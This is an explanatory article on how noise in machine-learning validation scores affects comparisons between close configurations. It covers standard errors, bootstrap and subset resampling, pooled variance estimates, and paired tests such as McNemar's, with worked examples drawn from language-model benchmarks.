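# Telling close model configurations apart: estimating validation noise by resampling, and how many evaluation instances are needed

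## Why a validation score is noisy

Developers improve machine-learning systems largely by trial and error. They change a setting, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model), the mix of training data or the wording of a prompt, and then check whether the system got better, usually by scoring it on a fixed set of questions or tasks. The score depends partly on chance, because a different but equally good set would have given a slightly different score. This hardly matters when one setting performs much better than another, but when two perform about equally well, chance can determine which one scores higher.

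Suppose configuration A answers 80% of 1,000 validation questions correctly and configuration B answers 81%. The only evidence that B is better is a net difference of ten questions.

A configuration is one choice of training or system settings. Repeating a training run with the same settings produces a slightly different model. An instance is a single item in an evaluation set, such as a question, an image or a task. Developers compare configurations on the validation set and hold back a separate test set for a final check on the winner. Many authors swap the two names. The arithmetic below holds for both sets, except that the winner's validation score tends to be too high when the winner was picked from many candidates.

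### The instances as a sample

The developer mainly wants to know how the model will do on questions beyond those 1,000, since users will ask different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the 1,000 questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A model's true accuracy is then its accuracy over that whole population, and its validation score is an estimate of it from 1,000 draws. Few people who build evaluation sets draw questions at random, but generalizing from these questions to new ones requires some assumption like this.

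Sometimes only the questions on the test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with a published list of questions and of important open problems, where the goal is a single success. On a fixed list like that, B beat A by 810 to 800, and the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. *New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar ones. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, so two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

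The population also includes only questions of the kind that the set's makers would have written. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a model that passes 430 of 500 questions, from which a reader concludes that it has strong reasoning ability. More questions of the same kind would help estimate the 86% pass rate more precisely, but neither they nor the arithmetic that follows can support a conclusion about reasoning in general.

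### From one instance to the whole score

Each instance scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard deviation (SD) of one instance's result measures how far that result typically lies from its mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, each result is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the average result is 0.8. A result of 1 is 0.2 above the average and a result of 0 is 0.8 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 and the SD is 0.4. For any true accuracy p, the variance is p(1−p), so the SD of one result is √(p(1−p)).

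A validation score is the average of n such results, and it varies much less than any one of them, because good luck on some questions offsets bad luck on others. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a note for a machine-learning course, has the short derivation. Write σ for the SD of one result. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total of n results has variance nσ². The average is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves σ²/n, and the square root gives the score SD, which statisticians call the standard error:

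score SD = σ/√n, which for right-or-wrong scoring is √(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error for configuration A is 0.4/√1,000 = 0.0126, or about 1.26 percentage points. For B it is 1.24 points. The one-point gap between their scores is smaller than the typical error in either score.

The table has the score SD, in percentage points, for a few sizes and accuracies.

| Instances | True accuracy 50% | 80% | 95% |
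|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of instances, so halving it takes four times as many instances, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks, retrained, and scored each model on the instances left out of the draw. The spread of the scores was close to what the formula √(p(1−p)/n) predicts.

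The p(1−p) shortcut rests on two conditions, and published work has violated both. The first is that every result is 0 or 1. If graders give partial credit, the shortcut overestimates the noise. A model that scored exactly 0.8 on every question would have no spread in its scores, but the shortcut would give a standard deviation (σ) of 0.4. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Computing σ from the actual scores avoids it.

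The other condition is that the instances are independent, and violating it does more harm because it makes the noise look too small. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. For Anthropic's models, Miller computed a DROP score SD of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the grouping, about three times as much. The 9,622 questions therefore give about the same precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

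### The shape of the noise

The score SD gives the size of a typical error. How often errors of a given size occur also depends on the shape of the distribution. For averages, that shape is usually the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which is completely determined by its mean and SD. About two thirds of values lie within one SD of the mean, and about 95% lie within two.

Each result is either 0 or 1, but the average over many questions is approximately normally distributed. This follows from the central limit theorem, which holds for independent results with any distribution, provided their variance is finite. In a set of 1,000 questions, no one question can move the score by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The score lands far from the true accuracy only if chance pushes the results of many questions in the same direction, which is rare. Small imbalances are common,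 so the distribution peaks near the true accuracy and thins out on either side.

Wang counts somewhat more than 100 instances as "many." The Edinburgh note warns that the approximation is poor several SDs from the mean, so a probability of one in a million calculated from it deserves little weight. The approximation needs more care when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, or when a few instances dominate the score.

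If A's true accuracy is exactly 80%, it would score between 78.7% and 81.3% on about two thirds of possible 1,000-question sets, and between 77.5% and 82.5% on about 95% of them. A could therefore easily have scored 81% on a different set.

### False positives and power

B's score is noisy too, so the gap between the scores contains noise from both. If the developer had scored A and B on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the SD of the gap would be √(1.26² + 1.24²), or 1.77 points, and the observed gap of one point is a little over half of that. Two models of exactly equal accuracy would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 57% of the time. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists the random choice of test set first among the sources of variation that a test must control, because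 one classifier may beat another on a particular test set even though the two perform identically on the whole population.

A statistical test turns this reasoning into a rule that the developer declares a difference only if the gap exceeds some threshold. The false-positive rate is how often the rule declares a difference when there is none (a Type I error), and researchers usually set it at 5%. For a normally distributed gap, that puts the threshold at 1.96 SDs of the gap, which here is 3.5 points. The rule can also miss a real difference (a Type II error). Power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

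If B really is one point better, a test with a threshold of 3.5 points would find a difference only about 9% of the time. The developer therefore learns very little when the test finds none, as here, because that result is likely whether the models are equal or B is one point better. Lowering the threshold would raise the power but also produce more false positives. The only way to improve both is to reduce the noise. Scoring both models on the same questions, as this developer did, often reduces it, provided the analysis takes the pairing into account.

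If the developer must pick one today, and had no reason beforehand to favour either, B is the better bet, at odds of roughly 70 to 30 by the separate-sets arithmetic. But the evidence is too weak to claim that B's settings are an improvement. For close cases, the Edinburgh note sensibly recommends the model that is easier to maintain or uses less computer time.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the noise in their benchmarks with years of published records on the same tasks and found that the noise was about as large as the individual improvements. They also simulated the common practice of training each method once and declaring one the winner if it leads by more than a fixed margin, which they set to the average published improvement. This gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences worth finding.

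### Three sources of noise and two questions

Those simulations included more than the luck of the questions. Three things can move a validation score while the configuration stays the same:

- Instance noise comes from which instances the validation set happens to contain.
- Answer noise comes from a model's answering the same instance differently on another try, as language models commonly do.
- Training-run variation is the difference in true quality between trained models from one configuration, and in a case that Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, gives his students, 100 runs of identical code had error rates from 0.82% to 1.3%.

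Wang calls instance noise "data noise" and answer noise "prediction noise", and he includes the randomness of training in prediction noise. Treating training randomness separately is more useful here, because asking one trained model the same question many times averages out answer noise but not training randomness. When a model answers each question once, √(p(1−p)/n) covers both instance noise and answer noise. It does not cover variation between training runs, which can't be measured from the results of a single trained model.

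Whether that omission matters depends on what the developer means by "is B better?" The question can be about which of two trained models is more accurate, or about which of two configurations tends to produce the more accurate model. Dietterich illustrated the difference with two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one classifier into the product, so it needs to know whether that classifier is the best one available. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter ships the learning method, which then trains a new filter on each customer's mail, so the accuracy of any single filter trained in the company's laboratory doesn't matter.

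Machine-learning developers face both situations. A developer about to deploy the model trained with configuration B is in the blood-cell case. One who wants to use B's learning rate in the next, larger training run, or to publish the finding that this learning rate works better, is in the junk-mail case. For a change of prompt, the two questions are the same, because both configurations use the same trained model and no training takes place.

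More validation instances only help compare the models already trained. With a million questions, the score SD would fall to 0.04 points, and a one-point lead would leave no reasonable doubt that this trained model from B beats this one from A. But if the developer trained both configurations again, A could still come out ahead. According to the Edinburgh note, an error bar on a test score applies to one fitted model and does not cover what would happen if training ran again. Dietterich argued that a test of this has to run the training several times and measure how much the resulting models differ.

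## Measuring the noise by resampling validation sets

A developer with a trained model can measure its instance noise directly by scoring it on many validation sets of the same size and seeing how much the score varies. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the set size n. It should match the validation set whose noise the developer wants to know, since larger sets are less noisy.
2. Draw B sets of n instances each.
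3. Score the trained model on every set, using the same summary of its results (usually an average) that the real comparison will use.
4. Take the standard deviation of the B scores, dividing the sum of squared distances by B − 1 instead of B.

The result is an estimate of the score SD. For configuration A, which gets 80% of its questions right, sets of 1,000 questions should give an SD close to the 1.26 points from the formula √(p(1−p)/n). If all the sets are drawn from instances the developer already has, the model needs to answer each instance only once. The developer can store each answer's score as a zero or one and draw the sets from those scores. Drawing ten thousand sets of 1,000 takes about a second on a laptop.

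The SD reflects only what changes between draws. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), a study of detectors that flag unusual inputs to language models, scores each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unusual input above a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing). Over 100 redraws of the evaluation data, the SD of the AUROC was between 0.025 and 0.041, depending on the task. Changing only the random seed used to match the texts for length moved the scores much less. A developer who varied only that seed would have badly underestimated the noise, so step 2 needs the most care.

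### Fresh sets

The cleanest method is to draw new instances every time, either by generating them with a program or by sampling from a pool so large that the sets hardly overlap. *AQA-Bench* (2024), which tests language models on procedures such as searching a graph, generates its test cases by program. One of its tasks has up to 9 × 10¹⁶ possible cases, and the published test set has 400 per task. To check whether 400 was enough, the researchers generated three more sets of the same size and scored two models on all four. The gaps between the average score and the highest and lowest were small compared with the differences between models, so they used only the first set for all other results.

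Four sets are enough to catch gross instability, but they give only a rough estimate of the SD and are little help in comparing two models a point apart.

Drawing fresh samples also works for scores more complicated than an average. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) evaluates image generators with a curve showing the trade-off between how realistic the outputs are and how much of the variety in real data they cover. The researchers drew 100 sets of 10,000 points, computed the curve on each, and took the mean and SD along the curve. At that size, the curves varied little enough to compare generators reliably.

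### Subsets of a pool

Most developers have a limited pool of instances. Suppose one draws random subsets of 1,000 from a pool of 2,000 labelled questions, without repeating a question within a subset. Two subsets share 500 questions on average, so their scores will vary less than scores on independent samples of 1,000 would. If n were 2,000, every subset would be the whole pool and the SD would be zero, even though the pool is only one sample of the questions users might ask.

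The size of the error is known for averages. As the University of British Columbia's *Sampling from Finite Populations*, a set of lecture notes, derives, drawing n instances from N without replacement multiplies the variance of the average by (N−n)/(N−1). The SD is therefore too small by a factor of about √(1−n/N), and dividing by that factor corrects it. For a model with 80% accuracy and subsets of 1,000, the uncorrected SD would be:

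| Pool size N | SD over subsets (points) | SD over new sets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

With a pool ten times the size of the subsets, the error is about 5% and hardly matters.

The smaller figure is sometimes the right one. Running an agent on a long task can be expensive, so a developer might run 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks and want to know how far that score is likely to be from the score on all 1,000. The error then comes only from the random choice of tasks, and the SD is √0.8, or about 0.89, times the larger figure. In NIST's terms, the developer is estimating benchmark accuracy rather than generalized accuracy.

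### The bootstrap

Usually there is only the validation set, with no pool to draw from. The bootstrap draws n times with replacement from its n instances. Each draw picks from the full set, so some instances appear more than once in a resample and about 37% don't appear at all. *The use of bootstrap methods for analysing health-related quality of life outcomes* points out that without replacement, every resample would be the same data in a different order, with the same average.

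Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why this works. Ideally one would draw many sets from the population. Since that isn't possible, the bootstrap draws from the data in hand, which is the best available estimate of the population. For configuration A, the set holds 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so each draw picks a right answer with probability 0.8. A resample of 1,000 therefore behaves like 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the SD of its average is again 1.26 points. So for right-or-wrong scoring, the bootstrap and the formula must agree, apart from the small randomness of the simulation.

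The resampled scores centre on the model's observed score, here 80%, whatever its true accuracy. If the 1,000 questions happened to be easy and A's true accuracy is 78%, resampling them won't reveal that. Hesterberg therefore recommends using the bootstrap to measure an estimate's accuracy, and warns against using it to improve the estimate.

Resampling also makes the noise look slightly too small, by a factor of √((n−1)/n) for an average. The estimate is about 0.05% too small with 1,000 instances and 5% too small with ten. When the resampling is done within groups, n is the size of each group. Hesterberg once taught a course for the UK Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey with only two people in each stratum (a separately sampled subgroup). Resampling within strata would have made the SD too small by a factor of √½, or about 29%. An evaluation set with two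 tasks in each of many categories would have the same problem if a developer resampled within categories.

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample data the way they were sampled. DROP's questions are grouped by passage, so the developer should draw whole passages with replacement and include every question from each. Resampling single questions would repeat the plain formula's mistake because, as Miller notes, the bootstrap also assumes independent draws.

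The same applies when a model answers each question several times to average out answer noise. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post on the job-search company's engineering blog, resamples the questions and keeps all the answers to each question drawn. Resampling answers one by one would treat five answers to each of 200 questions as answers to 1,000 separate questions.

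The number of resamples, B, affects only one of the two errors described in lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025). The first error arises because the validation set differs from the population, and only more instances can reduce it. The second arises because B is finite, and more resamples can make it as small as needed. The slides suggest at least 200 resamples for a variance and 1,000 for a confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%). Hesterberg considers 1,000 adequate for rough work but recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters, because estimates of the distribution's tails converge slowly.

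### How precisely B scores determine the SD

An SD estimated from a few sets is itself noisy. For B normally distributed values, *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators* (Ahn and Fessler, 2003) gives the SD's relative error as about 1/√(2(B−1)). The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for the true SD, calculated with a formula from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software.

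| Sets drawn (B) | Typical error of the estimated SD | 95% range for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.62 to 2.45 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.96 to 1.05 |

These figures assume independent sets. For bootstrap resamples they cover only the error from a finite B.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a small language model to work out string transformations from examples. For example, given that "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", the model has to write a program that also gets further examples right. Strozzi scored the starting model on six evaluation splits of 200 tasks. It solved 51, 48, 50, 40, 53 and 51 of them, an average of 24.4% with an SD of 2.3 percentage points. The binomial formula gives an SD of √(0.244 ×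 0.756/200), or 3.0 points.

Strozzi used the same 200 tasks, each with 12 examples, in all six splits. The random seed of a split decides only which two examples the model sees and which ones are used to check its program. The 2.3 points therefore measure how much the score depends on the choice of examples within those 200 tasks, which is what Strozzi means by "split noise". They leave out the variation that would come from drawing 200 other tasks, so they don't show that the formula exaggerates the noise by about a third.

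We would expect the 2.3 figure to be smaller than 3.0, because it covers only the chance variation from the examples, while the formula also includes variation from the tasks. If both figures are accurate, the tasks would account for √(3.0² − 2.3²), or about 2 points, since variances add.

Six splits are too few for that subtraction. With six scores, the 95% range for the true SD runs from 1.4 to 5.7 points. Even with six entirely separate sets of tasks and a true SD of 3.0, Strozzi would have gotten an estimate of 2.3 or lower about 28% of the time. The estimate also depends heavily on the split with 40 solved tasks, since the other five have an SD of 0.9 points. Reliably telling a true SD of 2.3 from one of 3.0 would take around 50 splits.

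A single split gives a better estimate of the noise from drawing new tasks than the totals of six splits do. The formula requires only the model's accuracy, and a typical error of 3 points in that accuracy changes the resulting SD by about 4%. The 200 individual results in a split help show how much results vary, and reducing them to one total discards that information.

When repeated runs are the only option, a developer can pool them across configurations. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on counting objects in images, runs each of its 18 combinations of model and condition three times on the same frozen images. These repeats measure answer noise rather than validation noise, but pooling works the same way for both. *DecoyCount* calls an SD from three repeats "too unstable", so it averages the variances of all 18 combinations and takes the square root, which gives an SD of 0.70 points.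 This pooled SD has a relative error of about 12%, compared with 50% for the SD of a single combination.

Pooling assumes that the combinations are about equally noisy. The 18 separate SDs ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, a factor of 13, but with three repeats each, chance alone would typically produce a factor of eight or nine even if the true SDs were identical. Better evidence against equal noise is that one model, Kimi-k3, was the noisiest under every condition. The pooled SD is probably too small for that model and too large for the steadier ones.

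### Judging a gap

If two configurations have scores from separate sets, the luck in one score has nothing to do with the luck in the other, and the variances add:

SD of the gap = √(SD₁² + SD₂²)

When the two SDs are equal, the SD of the gap is √2 times either one, so the usual threshold of 1.96 SDs of the gap is 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77 score SDs. *DecoyCount* applies this rule to its pooled SD, gets a threshold of 1.93 points and calls every smaller difference flat, which is a little too strong because a gap below the threshold may be real.

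The observed gap between configurations A and B is one point, which is 0.56 times its SD of 1.77 points. This ratio is the z-score. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large 57% of the time. This probability is the two-sided p-value, and it would have to be below 5% for the difference to be statistically significant.

Resampling gives the same answer without a normal table. The developer resamples A's results and, independently, B's, subtracts the averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. The differences centre on the observed one-point gap, with an SD of about 1.77 points, and the middle 95% run from roughly −2.5 to +4.5. Zero is well inside that range, so the data are compatible with no difference between A and B.

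Hesterberg does this with real data on the minutes of advertising per half-hour of television, using ten half-hours from basic cable channels and ten from channels that cost extra. The averages were 9.21 and 6.87 minutes, respectively. The bootstrap SDs of these averages were 0.42 and 0.62, which combine to 0.75 by the rule above. Resampling the difference directly gave 0.76. The middle 95% of the resampled differences ran from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes, so the gap is larger than chance would readily produce.

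The SD of the gap also shows how often the scores come out in the wrong order. If B is truly one point better, A will score higher about 29% of the time, counting half of any ties as wins for A. This falls to about 13% for a true gap of two points, and to between 2% and 3% for a gap of 3.5 points. These estimates treat the two sets of results as independent, but A and B answered the same 1,000 questions, and a paired comparison can usually detect smaller gaps.

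### Dividing by the square root of B

A common mistake is to divide the SD of the B resampled scores by √B, as one would to get the standard error of an average. With 10,000 resamples, this would shrink A's SD from 1.26 points to 0.013. The one-point gap would then be more than 50 SDs wide, and a large enough B would make almost any other gap that wide too.

The SD of the resampled scores is already the standard error. Dividing it by √B would instead measure how closely the average of the resampled scores matches the score on the original set, which the developer knows exactly. Hesterberg mentions that some people distrust the bootstrap because it seems to create data out of nothing. Dividing by √B would indeed do that, by treating 10,000 resamples of the same 1,000 questions as ten million separate questions.

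Dividing the SD by the square root of the number of sets is valid if the sets are fresh and independent and the developer also reports the average over all of them. Four sets of 400 new cases amount to one set of 1,600, and the average over them has half the SD of one set's score. Strozzi's six splits only partly meet this condition. Dividing 2.3 by √6 gives 0.9 points, which is a reasonable estimate of the error in the model's average over different choices of examples on those 200 tasks. It does not estimate the error for new tasks, because all six splits come from the same task bank.

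*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used simulated regression data to measure how much sharing a set in this way increases noise. In each of 1,000 simulations, the researchers fitted a model 20 times and averaged the 20 scores, using either a single division into training and test data or 20 different random divisions. The averages varied 1.7 to 2.0 times as much when all 20 fits used the same division. Repeating the fits on fixed test data averages out the randomness of the fits, but not the randomness from the choice of test data.

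Confidence intervals computed from overlapping subsets also need a correction. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which studies how to choose a small number of informative benchmarks, evaluates methods over 50 random splits of a collection of models into training and validation sets. It uses Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which multiplies the variance over splits by 1/50 plus the ratio of validation size to training size, instead of by 1/50 alone. Where that ratio was about 1, the factor rose from 0.02 to 1.02, and the interval became about 7.1 times as wide.

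### Reading overlapping error bars as a test

Charts often show each score with an error bar, and readers who treat two scores as different only when the bars don't overlap will miss many real differences. If the bars are 95% intervals, extending 1.96 SDs either way, two bars of equal length stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92 SDs, but a gap of 2.77 SDs is enough for significance at the 5% level. For A and B, the bars would separate at a gap of 4.9 points, while a gap of 3.5 points is already significant. Two equally good models would show separate bars only about 0.6% of the time, not the 5% readers probably have in mind.

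Some charts draw bars of one SD either way, which can lead to the opposite error of seeing a difference that isn't there. These bars stop overlapping when the gap between two models reaches two SDs, which happens about 16% of the time even when the models are equally good.

A related habit is to check whether someone else's published score falls inside the interval around one's own. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026), a study of software that finds flaws in images of tissue slides, rejects this as a test of agreement. The interval around one's own score covers only how much that score would vary with a different validation sample, and the published score is noisy too. If the published score came from a separate set of the same size, it would fall outside the interval about 17% of the time instead of 5%, even if the two models were equally good.

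The remedy is to compute one interval for the gap between two configurations and check whether it contains zero. Strozzi did something similar by looking at the gain on each split when the intervals for successive rounds of training overlapped. After the first round, the gain was positive on all six splits.

### Formula or bootstrap

Bootstrapping an average is common practice, and Miller mentions OpenAI's evaluation software as an example. But Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", since the central limit theorem already covers plain averages. This is right for configurations A and B, where the one-line formula gives the same 1.26 points as 10,000 resamples.

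The bootstrap is useful when the score is not an average. The software in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* computes a pooled ratio by summing counts over all images and dividing one total by another. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 flaws in one image and 1 of 10 in another. Its pooled score is 91/110, or 83%, while the average of the two images' scores is 50%. Because the pooled score is not the average of per-image scores, σ/√n does not apply. The study instead resamples whole images and recomputes the ratio each time. It draws images with and without flaws separately, so that the number of each is the same in every resample.

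Step 3 can also include tuning a method before testing it. *RANSAC Scoring Done Right* (2026) compares methods for estimating the geometry between two photographs. Each method has a setting that the user must tune on validation data. The researchers drew 1,000 validation sets at each size from 2 to 1,024 image pairs, tuned the methods on them, and recorded the resulting error on test data. On one benchmark, the older methods needed 128 times as much validation data as the new ones before their tuning settled. No textbook formula gives the noise of tuning and then testing a method, but the same resampling loop can measure it.

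Even for averages, resampling is an easy way to check a formula or the code that computes it. Bootstrapping the scores would have exposed the partial-credit mistake in Meta's Llama 3 report, because the bootstrap SD would have been smaller than the formula's. It would have exposed the other common error, treating DROP's questions as independent, only if the person doing the check knew to resample passages. The bootstrap is least reliable for scores that depend on a handful of instances. Hesterberg warns that it fails entirely for a maximum, since no resample can contain a value larger than the largest in the original sample.

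## Testing both models on the same instances

Configurations A and B answered the same 1,000 questions, so the random choice of questions affects both scores. If the set happens to contain many easy questions, both scores go up and the gap between them hardly changes. Adding the two variances, as one does for scores from separate sets, wrongly treats this shared variation as noise in the gap. A paired comparison avoids this by using the difference between the two models' results on each question.

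### The variance of a paired gap

Let a and b be the distances of the two models' results on one question from their own averages. The squared difference is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging this over questions gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of the products ab. It is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. With separate question sets it is zero, which leaves the rule for adding variances. The SD of the gap is √(Var(A − B)/n).

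Right-or-wrong scoring has a simpler form. The difference on a question is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let q_A be the share of questions that only A gets right and q_B the share that only B gets right. The average difference is q_A − q_B. The squared difference is 1 wherever the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is q_A + q_B. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

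Var(A − B) = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

Only the questions on which the models disagree contribute to the gap between their scores. Suppose A alone is right on 20 of the 1,000 questions and B alone is right on 30. Both are right on 780 and both are wrong on 170, so the scores are still 80% and 81%. The variance of the per-question difference is 0.05 − 0.0001 = 0.0499, so the SD of the gap is √(0.0499/1,000), or 0.71 points, compared with 1.77 points for separate sets.

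The same two scores can occur whether the models disagree on few instances or many. The last column of this table gives the p-value from an exact test described below.

| Only A right | Only B right | Disagreements | SD of the gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 55 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 152 | 162 | 314 | 1.77 | 0.61 |

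In the top row, B correctly answers every question that A does, plus ten more, so its one-point lead is strong evidence that it is better. In the bottom row, the models' errors are independent, so pairing doesn't help.

A reader with only the two published scores can't tell which row applies. Miller therefore recommends that developers also publish the correlation between the two models' results, since the SD of the gap can be calculated from the two score SDs and the correlation. If both score SDs equal s and the correlation is ρ, the SD of the gap is s√(2(1−ρ)). In the 20-to-30 case, ρ is 0.84.

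When the correlation is unknown, a rule of thumb from Wang can help. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, with one answer per question, the SD of the paired gap is usually about the same as the SD of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. For A and B, the rule gives an SD of 1.26 points for the gap and about 160 disagreements, so a pair with only 50 is unusually similar, as two versions of one model might be. Wang found exceptions on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models score close to random guessing, where the noise is closer to that of independent models.

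### McNemar's test

The 50 disagreements could have split 30 to 20 by chance. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test computes the probability that 50 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20, in either direction. This probability is about 0.20, so the evidence that B is better is weak.

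*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 instances, in which a repair method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right answer. The test ignores the 11 instances on which the two versions agree and treats the other nine as fair coin tosses. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. Nine of these have exactly eight heads and one has nine, so the chance of at least eight heads is 10/512. Doubling it to include the opposite direction gives a p-value of 0.039.

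For larger counts, the gap in the number of correct answers divided by the square root of the number of disagreements is approximately a z-score. For A and B it is 10/√50, or 1.41, which gives a p-value of 0.16. This shortcut gives p-values that are a little too low when disagreements are few, because the normal curve counts only about half the probability of the exact split that occurred. A split of 32 to 18 has a p-value of 0.048 by the shortcut and 0.065 by the exact test. With 50 disagreements, the exact test first reaches significance at 33 to 17, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with the 3.5 points needed when the models are tested on separate sets.

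In *DecoyCount*, a benchmark on counting objects in images, changing "are there" to "are visible" in the questions raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3.8-flash from 32.89% to 39.58%. The new wording corrected 246 answers and made 135 others wrong. The net gain of 111 is 5.7 times the square root of 381, the number of answers whose correctness changed, and the exact p-value is about one in 70 million.

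The disagreements also show how the effect of the new wording varied by kind of question. On questions where a printed number in the image suggests a wrong answer, the new wording corrected 51 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. On questions about dense scenes that can lead a model to estimate, it corrected 18 and made 34 wrong. The overall rise of 6.7 points does not reveal this decline on dense scenes.

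Two models can also disagree often and still be tied. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the disagreements between closely ranked models on a public leaderboard. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a Mistral model and Meta's Llama-3-8B disagree on 241 questions. One model is right on 121 of them and the other on 120, so the test gives no evidence about which is better.

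### The paired bootstrap

To adapt the bootstrap to paired data, the developer only has to score both models on the same resample. Each resample is a list of 1,000 questions drawn with replacement (or of whole passages, if the questions come in groups). The SD of the gaps between the two models' scores across resamples is the paired SD. For A and B it is 0.71 points, and the middle 95% of resampled gaps run from about −0.4 to +2.4. Drawing a separate list for each model would return the SD to 1.77 points, even though the underlying answers are unchanged.

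Wang shows why the bootstrap and McNemar's test nearly always agree. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of the resampled gap, counted in questions, is the number of disagreements minus a small term, (gap)²/n. For A and B that is 50 − 0.1, or 49.9, while the coin-toss model in McNemar's test uses 50. The difference matters only when the gap is large, and then the result is usually significant anyway.

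Testing on the same instances also helps a developer who must choose today. For the same one-point gap, the odds that B was better were about 70 to 30 with separate sets. They are about 92 to 8 when A alone succeeds on 20 instances and B alone on 30, if the developer had no reason beforehand to favour either configuration.

The bootstrap is most useful for scores that McNemar's test can't handle. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* scores software that detects flaws in tissue slides by F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. The test set has only 24 slides, and four of them contain 70% of the scored flaw area, so the F1 of a single detector is uncertain by about ±0.19. Yet the researchers could show that one addition to the training method raised F1 by 0.016, with a 95% interval from 0.0035 to 0.034. The two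 detectors did well and badly on the same slides, so nearly all of the variation between slides cancelled in the comparison.

Pairing helped much less when the researchers compared their detector with a dissimilar model, GrandQC, which was trained on slides with hand-labelled flaws. GrandQC led by 0.062, about four times the previous gap, but the interval ran from −0.068 to +0.213. GrandQC scored 0.38 higher than the detector on one slide and 0.24 lower on another, and pairing does not cancel differences like these.

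The study used a permutation test to get a p-value. The test randomly swaps the two detectors' results on each slide, recomputes the gap, and repeats this 100,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the real one. When each result is either right or wrong, this is the same test as McNemar's, because swapping affects the gap only on slides where the detectors' results differ, and on those slides each detector is equally likely to be assigned the right answer.

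### Two training runs on SWE-bench Verified

Wang applied these methods to two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. The validation set was SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model must fix real problems in software projects. He analysed the same results in four ways.

The first was the raw training curve, a plot of each run's score against the number of training steps. Run B scored higher than run A throughout, but every point on both curves comes from the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to suit B, B leads at every step, so a steady lead doesn't show that B is better in general.

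The second analysis resampled the 500 tasks separately for each run. A beat B on many of the resampled sets, so by this method the lead could not be distinguished from noise.

The third used the same resampled tasks for both runs. The gap was now 1.7 times its SD, for a p-value of about 0.09, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level.

In the fourth, Wang kept the pairing and averaged each run's results on each task over five consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the noise from single attempts. The z-score rose to 3.5, and two equally good runs would show a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time.

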